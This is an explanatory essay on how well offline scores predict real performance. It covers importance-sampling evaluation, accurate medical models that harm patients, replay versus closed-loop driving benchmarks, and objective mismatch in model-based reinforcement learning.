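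Chen and colleagues tested the policy in closed loop in CARLA, where other traffic can react to the car, so the results do not depend on the assumption that it doesn't. On CARLA's public leaderboard, the policy scored 31.4, compared with 25.0 for the previous best entry, which used forty times as much training data. On another benchmark, in dense traffic with an unfamiliar town and weather, it succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with 12% for a strong imitation policy.

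They acknowledge that the assumption "clearly does not hold". It probably does little harm when the right action doesn't depend on whether anyone reacts, such as staying in lane or stopping at a red light. In a merge, however, a car that yielded in the log will yield again even if the ego vehicle stays far away, and a car that did not yield will drive straight through the ego vehicle. A policy trained this way can learn to enter gaps that open by themselves, but not to edge over so that a driver opens one.

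### Reweighting the log

The best case for using a log is when software made the recorded decisions and sometimes chose at random. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy would do from data that another policy collected. The standard method, importance sampling, counts a recording more heavily if the tested policy was more likely than the logged policy to produce its actions:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ wᵢRᵢ, where wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

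Here Rᵢ is the total reward in recording i, b is the policy that collected the data, π is the tested policy, and n is the number of recordings. The weight wᵢ is the product of one ratio for each step.

Suppose software approaches the motorway 1,000 times. It merges with probability 0.9 if the other driver yields and 0.1 if not, and the recording shows 540 successful merges and 40 failures, a raw success rate of 93%. The tested policy always merges, so each success gets a weight of 1/0.9, each failure a weight of 1/0.1, and each approach without a merge a weight of zero. The weighted successes total 540/0.9 = 600, and dividing by 1,000 approaches gives the correct success rate of 60%. This calculation uses no model of the other drivers, but it depends on three conditions.

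- **Known action probabilities.** Software can store the probability of each action when it chooses it. For human drivers, researchers have to estimate the probabilities, and errors in them carry over into the result.
- **Coverage.** The logged policy must sometimes take every action that the tested policy would take. If the software had never merged without a yield, the formula would give 60% whether such merges always fail or always succeed.
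- **No hidden causes.** The recorded situation must include everything that influenced both the action and the result. If the analysts did not know about the yielding and used the overall merge rate of 58%, they would get 540/0.58 = 931 weighted successes, which is the misleading 93% again.

This method can require a lot of data. Suppose the tested policy always takes one particular action in each situation, and the logged policy takes the same action with probability 0.9. The chance that a 50-step recording matches the tested policy throughout is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Out of 10,000 recordings, about 52 would match and get a weight of 194 each, while the rest would get a weight of zero. At ten decisions per second, 50 steps cover only five seconds of driving. For ten seconds, about one recording in 38,000 would match. If the policies agree 99% of the time, though, 61% of 50-step recordings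 match, so the method is much better suited to testing small changes to an existing policy.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) calls this problem the curse of horizon. One refinement weights each reward using only the steps up to that point, and another divides by the sum of the weights. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that, in the worst case, both still need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* avoids multiplying the ratios by comparing how often the two policies visit each state. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that this method is not guaranteed to reduce the variance when a task has a fixed length, though under some conditions the variance grows polynomially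 rather than exponentially in very long tasks.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A predictor can be harmful to deploy even if it is still accurate once people act on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical cancer centre that treats all its patients with end-stage cancer with radiotherapy. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for patients with the longest expected survival, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing.

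Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts worse survival for them and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped and kept it for those it doesn't help. With invented survival rates and two groups of equal size, the results look like this:

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | All patients | AUC |
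|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: centre treats everyone | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
| After: centre treats only slow-growing tumours | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |

AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. It measures discrimination, the ability to tell the two groups apart. Here it improves because the new policy has worsened outcomes for patients who already had a poor prognosis.

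Van Amsterdam and colleagues' proof assumes a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, the new policy treats only one of the two groups the feature defines, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the policy treats the group with better predicted survival, and treatment never reduces survival, AUC cannot fall after deployment. The policy is harmful if it withdraws treatment from a group that benefited. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on the historical data.

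AUC can rise because a model helped patients. If doctors had previously treated no one, and the model led them to treat patients with a good prognosis, those patients would do better and AUC would rise. AUC can also fall because a model helped, for example when doctors use it to find high-risk patients and prevent their heart attacks. In numerical experiments with moderate treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised AUC by more than 0.1. They used no patient data, so the results show that harmful policies can raise AUC under ordinary conditions, but not how often this happens.

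In this example, the change would show up in the model's calibration, which is how closely predicted survival rates match actual ones. The model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% now survive. However, a score that measures only the size of the mismatch would also get worse if the model had improved survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, the new policy has had no effect on survival in either group.

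A policy can also prevent the collection of data that would show it is wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the technology improves, the hospital may not notice that it could now save some of them, because its new records contain no such patients who received ECMO.

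Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers get access to the model and others do not. The trial compares average patient outcomes between the two groups, so with enough patients it would detect the fall in survival from 60% to 50%. Comparing survival before and after deployment is easier, but other changes in care over the same period can distort the result.

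## How well do scores on recorded driving predict driving?

Since 2018, several groups have compared driving models' scores on recorded driving with how well the models drove in simulators. In most of these comparisons, distance from the recorded path was a poor predictor of simulator driving. Newer scores, which measure a plan's collisions and progress, seem to predict it better on average, but there is little evidence for this and some of the latest results suggest the opposite.

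### Steering error and success in a simulated town

The oldest of these comparisons, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018), used networks that are now out of date. It trained 45 of them to steer a car from camera images in CARLA, varying the amount of training data (from 0.2 to 80 hours), the cameras, the depth of the network and the loss function, among other things. The replay score was the mean squared error in steering angle on recordings of an automated expert. In the closed-loop test, each network attempted 25 trips through traffic, in a town and weather absent from its training data.

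When the recordings came from a forward-facing camera and the expert drove normally, the correlation between steering error and success rate had a magnitude of 0.39, so a linear fit accounts for only about 15% of the variation in success rate (0.39² ≈ 0.15). The magnitude rose to 0.54 when the researchers added noise to the expert's steering so that the recordings included recoveries. It rose to 0.77, which accounts for 59% of the variation, when they included images from two side cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right.

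The side cameras probably help here for the same reason as in training. Their images resemble the view from a car that has drifted, so a network has to steer back towards the road to score well on them.

Codevilla and colleagues also tried other error measures on the ordinary recordings. Absolute error, which gives large mistakes less weight than squared error, had a correlation of 0.61. Checking only whether the network steered in the same direction as the expert (left, right or straight on) gave 0.65. They expected adding up errors over successive moments to help, since this separates a steady pull to one side from a harmless wobble, but it didn't.

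The researchers computed the correlation of 0.39 after discarding the half of the models with the worse replay scores. This usually lowers a correlation, because the remaining scores are more alike. So 0.39 applies only to models that already replay well, and steering error may still be good at identifying very bad models. The researchers also chose the worse half separately for each error measure, so the correlations don't all refer to the same models.

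Noise in the driving test lowers the correlations too. A network whose long-run success rate is 50% can easily succeed on anywhere from 30% to 70% of 25 trips. The networks also controlled only the steering. The expert, which had access to the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian, controlled the throttle and brake, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about braking for other traffic.

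Still, of two networks with similar average steering errors, one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of its trips. Both often steered differently from the expert, but the network that crashed made a large error in the middle of a turn. A one-second error can end a trip, but it barely changes an average over two hours of recordings.

For an engineer choosing settings, perhaps the most useful result is that the version with the lowest squared error was also the best driver in 6 of 12 cases. Codevilla and colleagues compared versions for six settings, such as the loss function, in each of two towns. Picking at random would have been right in about 5 cases, because each setting had only two to four options and some of them tied for best. Choosing by the share of moments at which the steering was off by more than 10% of the expert's angle would have found the best driver in 10.

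### A low error without any camera images

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024), Li, Yu and colleagues examined nuScenes, a collection of real drives that developers of camera-based planners commonly used for replay tests. They trained a small network, Ego-MLP, whose only inputs are the car's speed, acceleration and heading and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two much larger networks that detect other road users and map the road from camera images before planning a path.

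| Model | Camera images | Ego status in the planner | Average displacement error | Paths that cross the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | no | yes | 0.83 m | 8.6% |
| Ego-MLP | no | yes | 0.35 m | 2.9% |
| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 m | 2.5% |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 m | 1.6% |
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 m | 1.9% |
| VAD | yes | no | 1.25 m | 3.8% |

The errors are averages over predictions one, two and three seconds ahead. The network without images has the lowest error in the table. Without ego status, UniAD and VAD have larger errors than a rule that keeps the car going straight at its current speed.

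One reason is that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, which a model can predict almost entirely from the car's present motion. Ego status also helps when the driver brakes or turns, because it shows what the driver has already started to do. In the running example, the human approaches a slower car at 20 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². One second into the braking, ego status gives a speed of 18 m/s and a deceleration of 2 m/s². A model that continues this motion predicts that the car will travel 18 × 3 − ½ × 2 × 3² = 45 metres in the next three seconds, which is how far it travels. The model's error is zero even though it has no information about the slower car.

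In closed loop, the model controls the car, and no recorded driver starts braking first. The same model starts at 20 m/s with no deceleration and keeps that speed. It closes the 30-metre gap at 8 m/s and hits the slower car after 3.75 seconds. This ego-status shortcut is a form of the causal confusion that made a network brake only when the brake light was on.

Large networks can use the shortcut even when they have cameras. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its planned paths hardly changed. With simulated rain on the images, the accuracy of its road map fell from 47.0 to 13.0, while its displacement error rose only from 0.37 to 0.45 metres. But when they set the car's input speed to 100 m/s, VAD planned wildly impractical paths.

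Li and colleagues proposed counting how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road, as in the last column of the table. This ranks the models differently. UniAD without ego status has almost three times the displacement error of Ego-MLP, but its planned paths cross the road edge less often. The usual collision rate did not distinguish Ego-MLP from UniAD with ego status, since it was 0.37% for both. These measurements show that a model can have a low displacement error without using its cameras, but they were all made on recordings, so they don't show how badly such a model would drive.

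### When a better replay score goes with worse driving

Dauner and colleagues had already measured both replay and closed-loop scores in 2023, on 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan. The replay score combines errors in position and heading over eight seconds, and is zero for any scenario where those errors are too large. The closed-loop scores come from 15-second simulations in which other vehicles either follow the Intelligent Driver Model (reactive) or repeat their recorded movements (non-reactive). All scores run from 0 to 100.

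| Planner | Replay | Closed loop, reactive | Closed loop, non-reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 55 | 59 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 38 | 77 | 76 |

PDM-Closed simulates fifteen candidates and picks the best. PDM-Open is a small network that receives only the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion. Of the six planners, PDM-Open has the best replay score and one of the worst driving scores. Across all six, the rank correlation between the replay score and the reactive driving score is −0.77.

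Some of the disagreement comes from lane choice. In one scenario, the Intelligent Driver Model takes a different lane from the human and drives in it without trouble, so it gets a low replay score and a high driving score. PDM-Open predicts the human's lane, but once it is in control, its errors accumulate until the car leaves the road.

Dauner and colleagues also changed one thing at a time, which is more informative than comparing unrelated planners. When they reduced the maximum acceleration of the Intelligent Driver Model to a tenth of its normal value, its replay score rose from 38 to 48, but its reactive driving score fell from 77 to 54. When they gave two seconds of motion history, in addition to the current state, to a version of PDM-Open without the centre line, its replay score rose from 69 to 72, but its reactive driving score fell from 51 to 38. This second result is consistent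 with the ego-status shortcut, as is the fact that PlanCNN, the best driver among the learned planners, does not receive ego status.

The replay score covers eight seconds of a planned path, but nuPlan's controller uses only the first two before the planner makes a new one, so the score partly measures something that never affects the car. Dauner and colleagues therefore left the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's path alone and trained a network to correct the rest. The resulting planner, PDM-Hybrid, scored 84 in replay instead of PDM-Closed's 42, and its driving scores stayed at 92 and 93. Including this seventh planner makes the negative correlation less than half as strong, so the size of the correlation depends more on which planners were available in 2023 than on driving in general.

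The results for PDM-Closed somewhat overstate how well it drives, because it chooses among its candidate plans with a scoring function that closely resembles the benchmark's own. But the Intelligent Driver Model has no such scoring function, and it still drove better than every learned planner in the comparison. All the planners also receive exact maps and the exact positions of other vehicles, which no camera-based system has.

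### Scoring a plan by rules instead of distance

The NAVSIM benchmark, which plays a single plan forward from a recorded moment, does not use distance from the human's path. The simulation lasts four seconds, and other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score in the first version of NAVSIM, called PDMS, is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC drops to zero or a reduced value if the plan causes a collision, and DAC does so if the car leaves the drivable area. TTC measures whether the car always keeps a safe time to collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures the car's progress as a fraction of the estimated distance it could safely have covered.

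Suppose a plan brakes smoothly behind the slower car, makes 80% of the possible progress, and gets full marks on everything else. Its score is (5 + 2 + 4)/12 = 0.92. With only 40% of the possible progress, it would still score (5 + 2 + 2)/12 = 0.75, but a plan with a DAC of zero scores zero. The overtaking path that had by far the worst displacement error in the earlier example could get full marks here.

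Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published NAVSIM results with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA. Bench2Drive's driving score is the average over routes of

percentage of the route completed × the product of all penalties

The penalty factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits another car and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. A separate success rate counts only routes completed without any violation. The rules come in two versions. One multiplies the score by 0.7 each time the car is too slow, while the other reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. The choice of version affects comparisons between papers, since a method called Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 under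 the first and 73.9 under the second.

Wang and colleagues first compared displacement error with the driving score across seven methods. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the numbers printed in their paper give −0.14. The squared differences in rank add up to 64, and 1 − 6 × 64 / (7 × 48) = −0.14. The correlation is still not statistically significant, as they concluded, because with seven methods it would have to be about 0.79 in size to pass the usual test.

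But seven methods are also too few to rule out a relationship. The sign of the rank correlation depends on one method, TCP, which has both the largest error (1.70 metres) and the lowest driving score (23.6). Without TCP, the correlation becomes +0.37, which means methods with larger errors tended to drive slightly better.

For PDMS, they found eight methods with results on both benchmarks, and the rank correlation was 0.90. The two benchmarks rank only 3 of the 28 pairs of methods differently. This agreement is far stronger than any reported for displacement error.

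Even so, a small difference in PDMS is weak evidence of a difference in driving score. WoTE and Hydra-NeXt have PDMS values of 88.3 and 88.6 but driving scores of 61.7 and 73.9. The correlation also depends partly on the weakest methods. It falls to 0.77 without UniAD and Hydra-MDP, which come last on both benchmarks, and a team choosing between strong candidates would care about the methods that remain.

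| Method | PDMS | Progress (EP) | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

SafeDrive is the clearest exception. It has the best results of the eight for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. It ranks third by PDMS but fifth by driving score, behind VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. They say NAVSIM rewards a planner for keeping its distance, but in a full drive the same planner is too slow and runs out of time.

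This explanation doesn't fit their own numbers very well. SafeDrive makes more progress on NAVSIM than either of the two methods that overtake it, and the driving scores in this comparison use the version of the rules without a penalty for slow driving. SafeDrive's driving score is 7 points below Hydra-NeXt's and 9 below VADv2's. Some of that gap may be noise, since Wang and colleagues note that the same model's score can vary by about 5 points between runs, but the cause of the rest is unclear.

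Of the separate parts of PDMS, progress has the highest rank correlation with the driving score, at 0.83. The correlation for collisions is only 0.45, probably because all eight methods have similar collision scores, between 97.8 and 99.5. Wang and colleagues also propose a shorter formula, NC × DAC × EP, which has a correlation of 0.90 as well. But adding DAC and EP gives 0.90 too, so eight methods are not enough to choose between formulas.

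The 0.90 correlation is across designs, which may differ in their image networks, sensors and training data, and a design's two results may come from different trained networks. UniAD, for example, has separate trained versions for NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The correlation therefore suggests that good designs tend to do well on both benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence that a particular network's NAVSIM score predicts how that network will drive.

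### Longer drives and simple turns

Two other studies from 2026 ran the same trained networks in both kinds of test. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 421 NAVSIM scenarios in a driving simulator. It scored each policy's four-second plans with the rules of NAVSIM's second version, then let the policy drive for 4, 8, 12 or 16 seconds. The correlation between the plan scores and the driving scores fell sharply once the drive lasted longer than the four-second plan.

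Compounding error would produce this result, since a sixteen-second drive consists mostly of situations that the policy brought about. But the correlations apparently come from five policies, so even one of 0.85 could easily be chance. The simulator's images also look different from the real images the policies learned from, which may have made their driving worse over time.

DiffusionDriveV2 is a version of an earlier planner, DiffusionDrive, trained further with rewards for good open-loop plans. It scores higher than the original on NAVSIM but did worse in Zhao and colleagues' eight-second drives. Its driving score there was 30, compared with 43 for the original, and it completed 46% of the route instead of 61%.

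Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, studied one basic manoeuvre, a turn of about 90 degrees at a junction. They collected 269 such turns from AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, three simulators that reconstruct realistic scenes from real drives. For comparison, they used 2,406 moments from NAVSIM at which the human driver turned by at least 30 degrees in the next four seconds. Four leading models planned the NAVSIM turns successfully 86% to 95% of the time but passed between 9% and 68% of the turns in the simulators, even though the rule for passing there was more lenient. Human drives replayed in the simulators passed 88% to 100% of the turns.

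Turns on NAVSIM are easier for several reasons.

- In about half of the samples, the car is already turning, and the models continue the movement almost every time.
- The command that tells the model where to go comes from the human's later path, and gives the right direction in 97% of the samples.
- A plan that goes straight on when it should start to turn usually stays on the road for four seconds, so it scores almost as well as a correct one.

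Gao and colleagues also altered the simulated drives to find out why turns failed. In turns that three models normally passed, they rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entry to the junction. Rotating it towards a model's weaker side made 18% to 32% of the turns fail, depending on the model, while rotating it towards the other side made none fail. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect. In turns that had failed, they then rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. This rescued about half of the turns, while rotating by the same angle in a random direction rescued almost none. Errors of this size would have little effect on a replay score.

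The models' NAVSIM scores also did not reliably predict which of them could turn. The last model in this table is a lane-keeping network that Gao and colleagues trained to make turns, partly with DAgger in AlpaSim.

| Model | PDMS | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
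| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Gao and colleagues' model | 88.5 | 76% | 56% | 47% |

The rank correlation between PDMS and turns passed is −0.9 in AlpaSim, −0.6 in Odyssey and +0.6 in HUGSIM. Five models are too few for any of these figures to mean much alone. The correlations differ partly because of where the models were developed. In both AlpaSim and HUGSIM, the two best models are ones whose developers trained them or reported results there. But nobody developed any of the five on Odyssey, where the model with the lowest PDMS passed the most turns.

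These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.90, because Bench2Drive's score is an average over many kinds of situation, and a model can do fairly well on average while being bad at turns. But they do mean that a model with a high NAVSIM score can still fail at an ordinary manoeuvre.

### When a replay score is informative

The best evidence in favour of replay scores comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company, in a 2025 technical report called *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, Waymo's researchers trained models of one architecture with increasing amounts of data and computation. Replay loss and closed-loop failures both fell along smooth curves. The curve for failures has the form

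failures(C) = a·Cᵇ + K

where C is the amount of computation, b is negative, and K is a level below which more computation doesn't help. If b were −0.5 and K were 1%, a model with a 9% failure rate would fail 5% of the time after a fourfold increase in computation, and 3% after another. Since the replay loss falls along its own curve, a lower loss goes with fewer failures throughout the series.

This makes sense, because models in one family receive the same inputs and learn from the same kind of data. If one uses a shortcut, the others probably do too, so the shortcut doesn't distort the comparison. More training then reduces most kinds of error together. But a different architecture or a new input can lower the replay loss by changing what the model relies on, and Wang and colleagues report that the relationship does not hold across architectures.

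The older CARLA experiment gives a rough check. Codevilla and colleagues trained versions of one network on 0.2, 1, 5 and 25 hours of driving. In the familiar town, the two versions with the least data had by far the largest errors and the lowest success rates, both 44%. But the 25-hour version succeeded on 76% of its trips and the 5-hour version on only 60%, even though the 25-hour version had a slightly larger squared error (0.0007 compared with 0.0005). So even within one family of models, the replay score identified the weak versions but ranked the two strongest in the wrong order. Zhao and colleagues are more sceptical, and cite two other studies of driving models as evidence that when more data improves replay scores, closed-loop driving does not reliably improve too.

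The results support using a replay score to compare versions of one model that differ mainly in the amount of data or computation used to train them, as long as their scores differ widely. The score is more useful if the recordings include recoveries or side views, and if it measures the part of the plan that the controller will execute. A team can check whether the score predicts driving for its own models by running some versions, including several of the best, in closed loop. It should repeat the check after changing the model's inputs or architecture, or after training directly on the replay score.

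Some bad scores are also more informative than good ones. If a model's plan leaves the road within four seconds of starting from a position where a human had the car under control, the model will probably leave the road when it is driving too. A plan that stays on the road is weaker evidence, because the model has not yet been tested from positions it reached by itself, which are harder. A large displacement error is little evidence of bad driving, since PDM-Closed had one and drove best in its comparison.

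## Can a more accurate model lead to worse decisions?

Suppose a planner has to choose one of 100 actions, the best of which is worth +2. Model A predicts every action's value exactly except one, which it rates at +3 when it is worth −2. Model B overrates every action by 1. Model A's mean squared error is 5²/100 = 0.25 and Model B's is 1, so Model A is four times as accurate by this measure.

But a planner that uses Model A picks the action rated +3 and loses 2. A planner that uses Model B picks the best action and gains 2, because adding 1 to every rating leaves their order unchanged. The average error gives little weight to a single large mistake, but that mistake determines which action the planner picks. Distribution shift isn't the cause, since the error is averaged over every action the planner could take.

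Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named this problem objective mismatch: engineers train a model to do well on one measure and hope that this improves another. In model-based reinforcement learning, engineers fit a learned simulator to recorded trials, then use it to find actions that earn a high reward. The two steps have different goals:

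training: choose the model that maximises Σ log p(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

control: choose the actions that maximise the expected value of Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)

The first sum, the log-likelihood, is high if the model gave a high probability to the next state s′ that followed each recorded state s and action a. The reward r appears only in the second sum, so training doesn't distinguish errors that ruin the task from errors that don't affect it.

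### Likelihood and reward on two simulated tasks

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a moving cart and 2,400 for making a simulated two-legged robot run. They compared each model's likelihood on three sets of data with the average reward over ten trials in which a planner used the model. On data from expert runs, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, but with wide scatter. On data spread over the full range of states and actions, there was no clear trend. This is partly because the models had learned from the planner's own trials, so they predicted badly in states the planner rarely visited, where errors had little effect on reward.

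The mismatch between accuracy and reward also appeared while a single model was training. On the pole task, the researchers tested the planner after each pass through the training data. With models that predict probabilities, the planner's reward peaked and later fell, even though the model's error on held-out data was still slowly decreasing after 500 passes.

They then tried to spoil a good model without lowering its likelihood. Planning with the original model earned a reward of 176 on the pole task, where the maximum is about 180. A search program adjusted only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to minimize the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood on held-out data dropped. The reward fell to 98, averaged over five trials, and the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert's run, the action sequences planned with the two models looked much the same except around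 one moment. The result shows that a likelihood score cannot rule out a bad model, though not how often ordinary training produces one, since the researchers were searching for one.

The proposed remedy gives more weight to training examples close to the best path through the task. The weight is proportional to e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance from that path. On the pole task, this weighting improved the reward when there was little training data, but made results more variable when there was more. Training only on examples very close to the path gave worse results, because the planner sometimes strayed from it and the model had not learned what happens there. The method also requires engineers to know the best path in advance, and if they do, they may have little need for a planner.

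### Why more search finds more errors

Model A's planner picked the one action out of 100 that the model had wrong. It did so because choosing the highest-rated action favours actions that the model overrates. When a planner or a trained policy chooses actions because the model overrates them, this is called model exploitation.

Even when a model's predictions have no overall bias, the option with the highest predicted value tends to turn out worse than predicted. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose that every candidate action is truly worth 0, and that the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of ten predicted values is then about 1.5 on average, and the highest of 100 is about 2.5.

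More search therefore raises the overstatement, but it doesn't always make the decision worse. The last two columns of this table assume that the true values vary as much as the errors do.

| Candidates | Predicted value of the choice, if all are worth 0 | Predicted value, if true values vary | True value, if true values vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
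| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

In the last column, a planner that considers more candidates finds better actions but overestimates their value by more and more. Searching more leads to worse decisions if a few errors are much larger than the differences between good actions. Model A's planner always picks the bad action when it considers all 100, but if it considered only ten, chosen at random, it would have just a 10% chance of encountering the bad one. An error shared by every action, like Model B's, doesn't change which action the planner picks.

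Training a policy inside a learned simulator is also a form of search, because each update favours whatever earned a high predicted reward. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot to open a drawer, using a standard method that trains the model for likelihood. The predicted values became very large during training, which they interpret as a sign of model exploitation. Engineers can check for such exploitation by comparing a policy's predicted reward with the reward it earns when they run it.

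### What a guarantee would require

Accuracy does guarantee good decisions if it holds for every option. If a model's error is at most e for each option, the option it ranks first is at most 2e worse than the best one. In the opening example, Model A's largest error is 5 and Model B's is 1, so the loss is at most 10 with Model A and 2 with Model B. The actual losses are 4 and 0.

For a policy that takes many steps, the simulation lemma connects the error in its total reward to the errors in single-step predictions. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version for a model trained on another policy's data:

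|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ C√εₘ + 2C√εₚ, where C = √2 · γ · Rₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)²

Here Ĵ(π) is the total reward that the model predicts for the policy π, and J(π) is the total reward that π would actually earn. Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible size of a one-step reward, and the discount factor γ gives a reward t steps ahead a weight of γᵗ, so later rewards count less. Both ε terms are upper bounds on a KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are the same. εₘ bounds the model's average single-step error over the situations and actions in the log, and εₚ bounds the difference between π and the logged policy in the situation where they differ most.

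If each reward is between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the total reward is at most 10 and C is about 127. With εₘ at 0.0001, the first term is about 1.3, which is a useful limit. But if the logged policy merges 90% of the time in some situation where the tested policy always merges, εₚ is at least −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and the second term is at least about 83. That is far above the maximum total reward of 10, so the bound is too loose to be informative. If the logged policy never merges there, εₚ is infinite. The true error may be far smaller than the bound, but an accurate fit to the log doesn't show that it is.

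The second term would disappear if engineers could measure εₘ over the situations that the tested policy reaches. The average over the log can be very different. Suppose a driving model is perfect except near the edge of the lane, where its KL divergence is 1, and that 0.1% of the log comes from there. Its average error on the log is 0.001. For a policy that spends half its time near the edge, the average error is 0.5, which makes the first term of the bound 22 times as large.

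Keeping the new policy close to the logged one makes the second term small, but Wei and colleagues point out that the goal is usually to improve quickly on the logged policy. They add that a model with limited capacity may never reach zero error, however much data it has.

### Remedies and their costs

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that propose remedies. Some methods reweight the training data, as Lambert and colleagues did, but they favour situations that the current policy reaches, so engineers don't need to know the best path. One paper in the review found that a model trained equally on all past data made larger errors on the most recent data, which came from policies closest to the current one. The paper's method stores earlier policies and gives more weight to data from those most like the current policy. The weights change whenever the policy does, so the model has to keep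 learning too.

Value equivalence takes a different approach. The value of a state is the total reward that a policy can expect from there, and a value-equivalent model only has to predict states with the right value. To decide when to brake, a planner needs the distance and speed of the car in front but not its colour, so the model can get the colour wrong at no cost. An early version trains the model to reduce

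[V(s′) − average V(ŝ′)]²

where V is the value, s′ is the recorded next state and ŝ′ is a next state drawn from the model. Because nobody knows the true values in advance, the method uses whichever value function gives the largest error. In a small test problem with a model too coarse to represent everything, this earned more reward than training for likelihood.

However, the model suits only some purposes. If engineers later add a penalty for splashing pedestrians, a model that has learned to ignore puddles is no use. The method doesn't always work well for its original purpose either. When Eysenbach and colleagues tried it on a simulated robot-hand task, it performed poorly, as did a weighted-likelihood method based on the work of Lambert and colleagues.

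Eysenbach and colleagues instead train the model and the policy together, with one objective for both. Leaving out constants, they replace the reward with

log r(s, a) + log [p(s′ | s, a) / q(s′ | s, a)]

where p is the real probability of the next state and q is the model's. If the model makes a lucky result ten times as probable as it really is, the second term subtracts 2.3. Nobody knows p, so a classifier that learns to tell real transitions from generated ones estimates the ratio. The objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of the true expected reward, so a policy cannot raise it just by exploiting the model.

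In a grid world with walls, the researchers forced the model to make the same prediction for every square in a 3 × 3 block, so it could not represent the walls properly. Without the correction, the policy tried to go through a wall. With it, the policy avoided the areas where the model was unreliable and reached its goal.

However, the bound holds only if the classifier is as good as possible. The correction also discourages the policy from exploring places where the model is still poor, and it made results worse on larger robot tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues left it out of the policy's reward in those experiments, so the bound no longer applied. The training also deliberately biases the model towards optimistic predictions. In one task, the model predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's arm before the arm had touched it. This optimism may help a policy learn, but it makes the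 model unsuitable for predicting where the puck will actually go.

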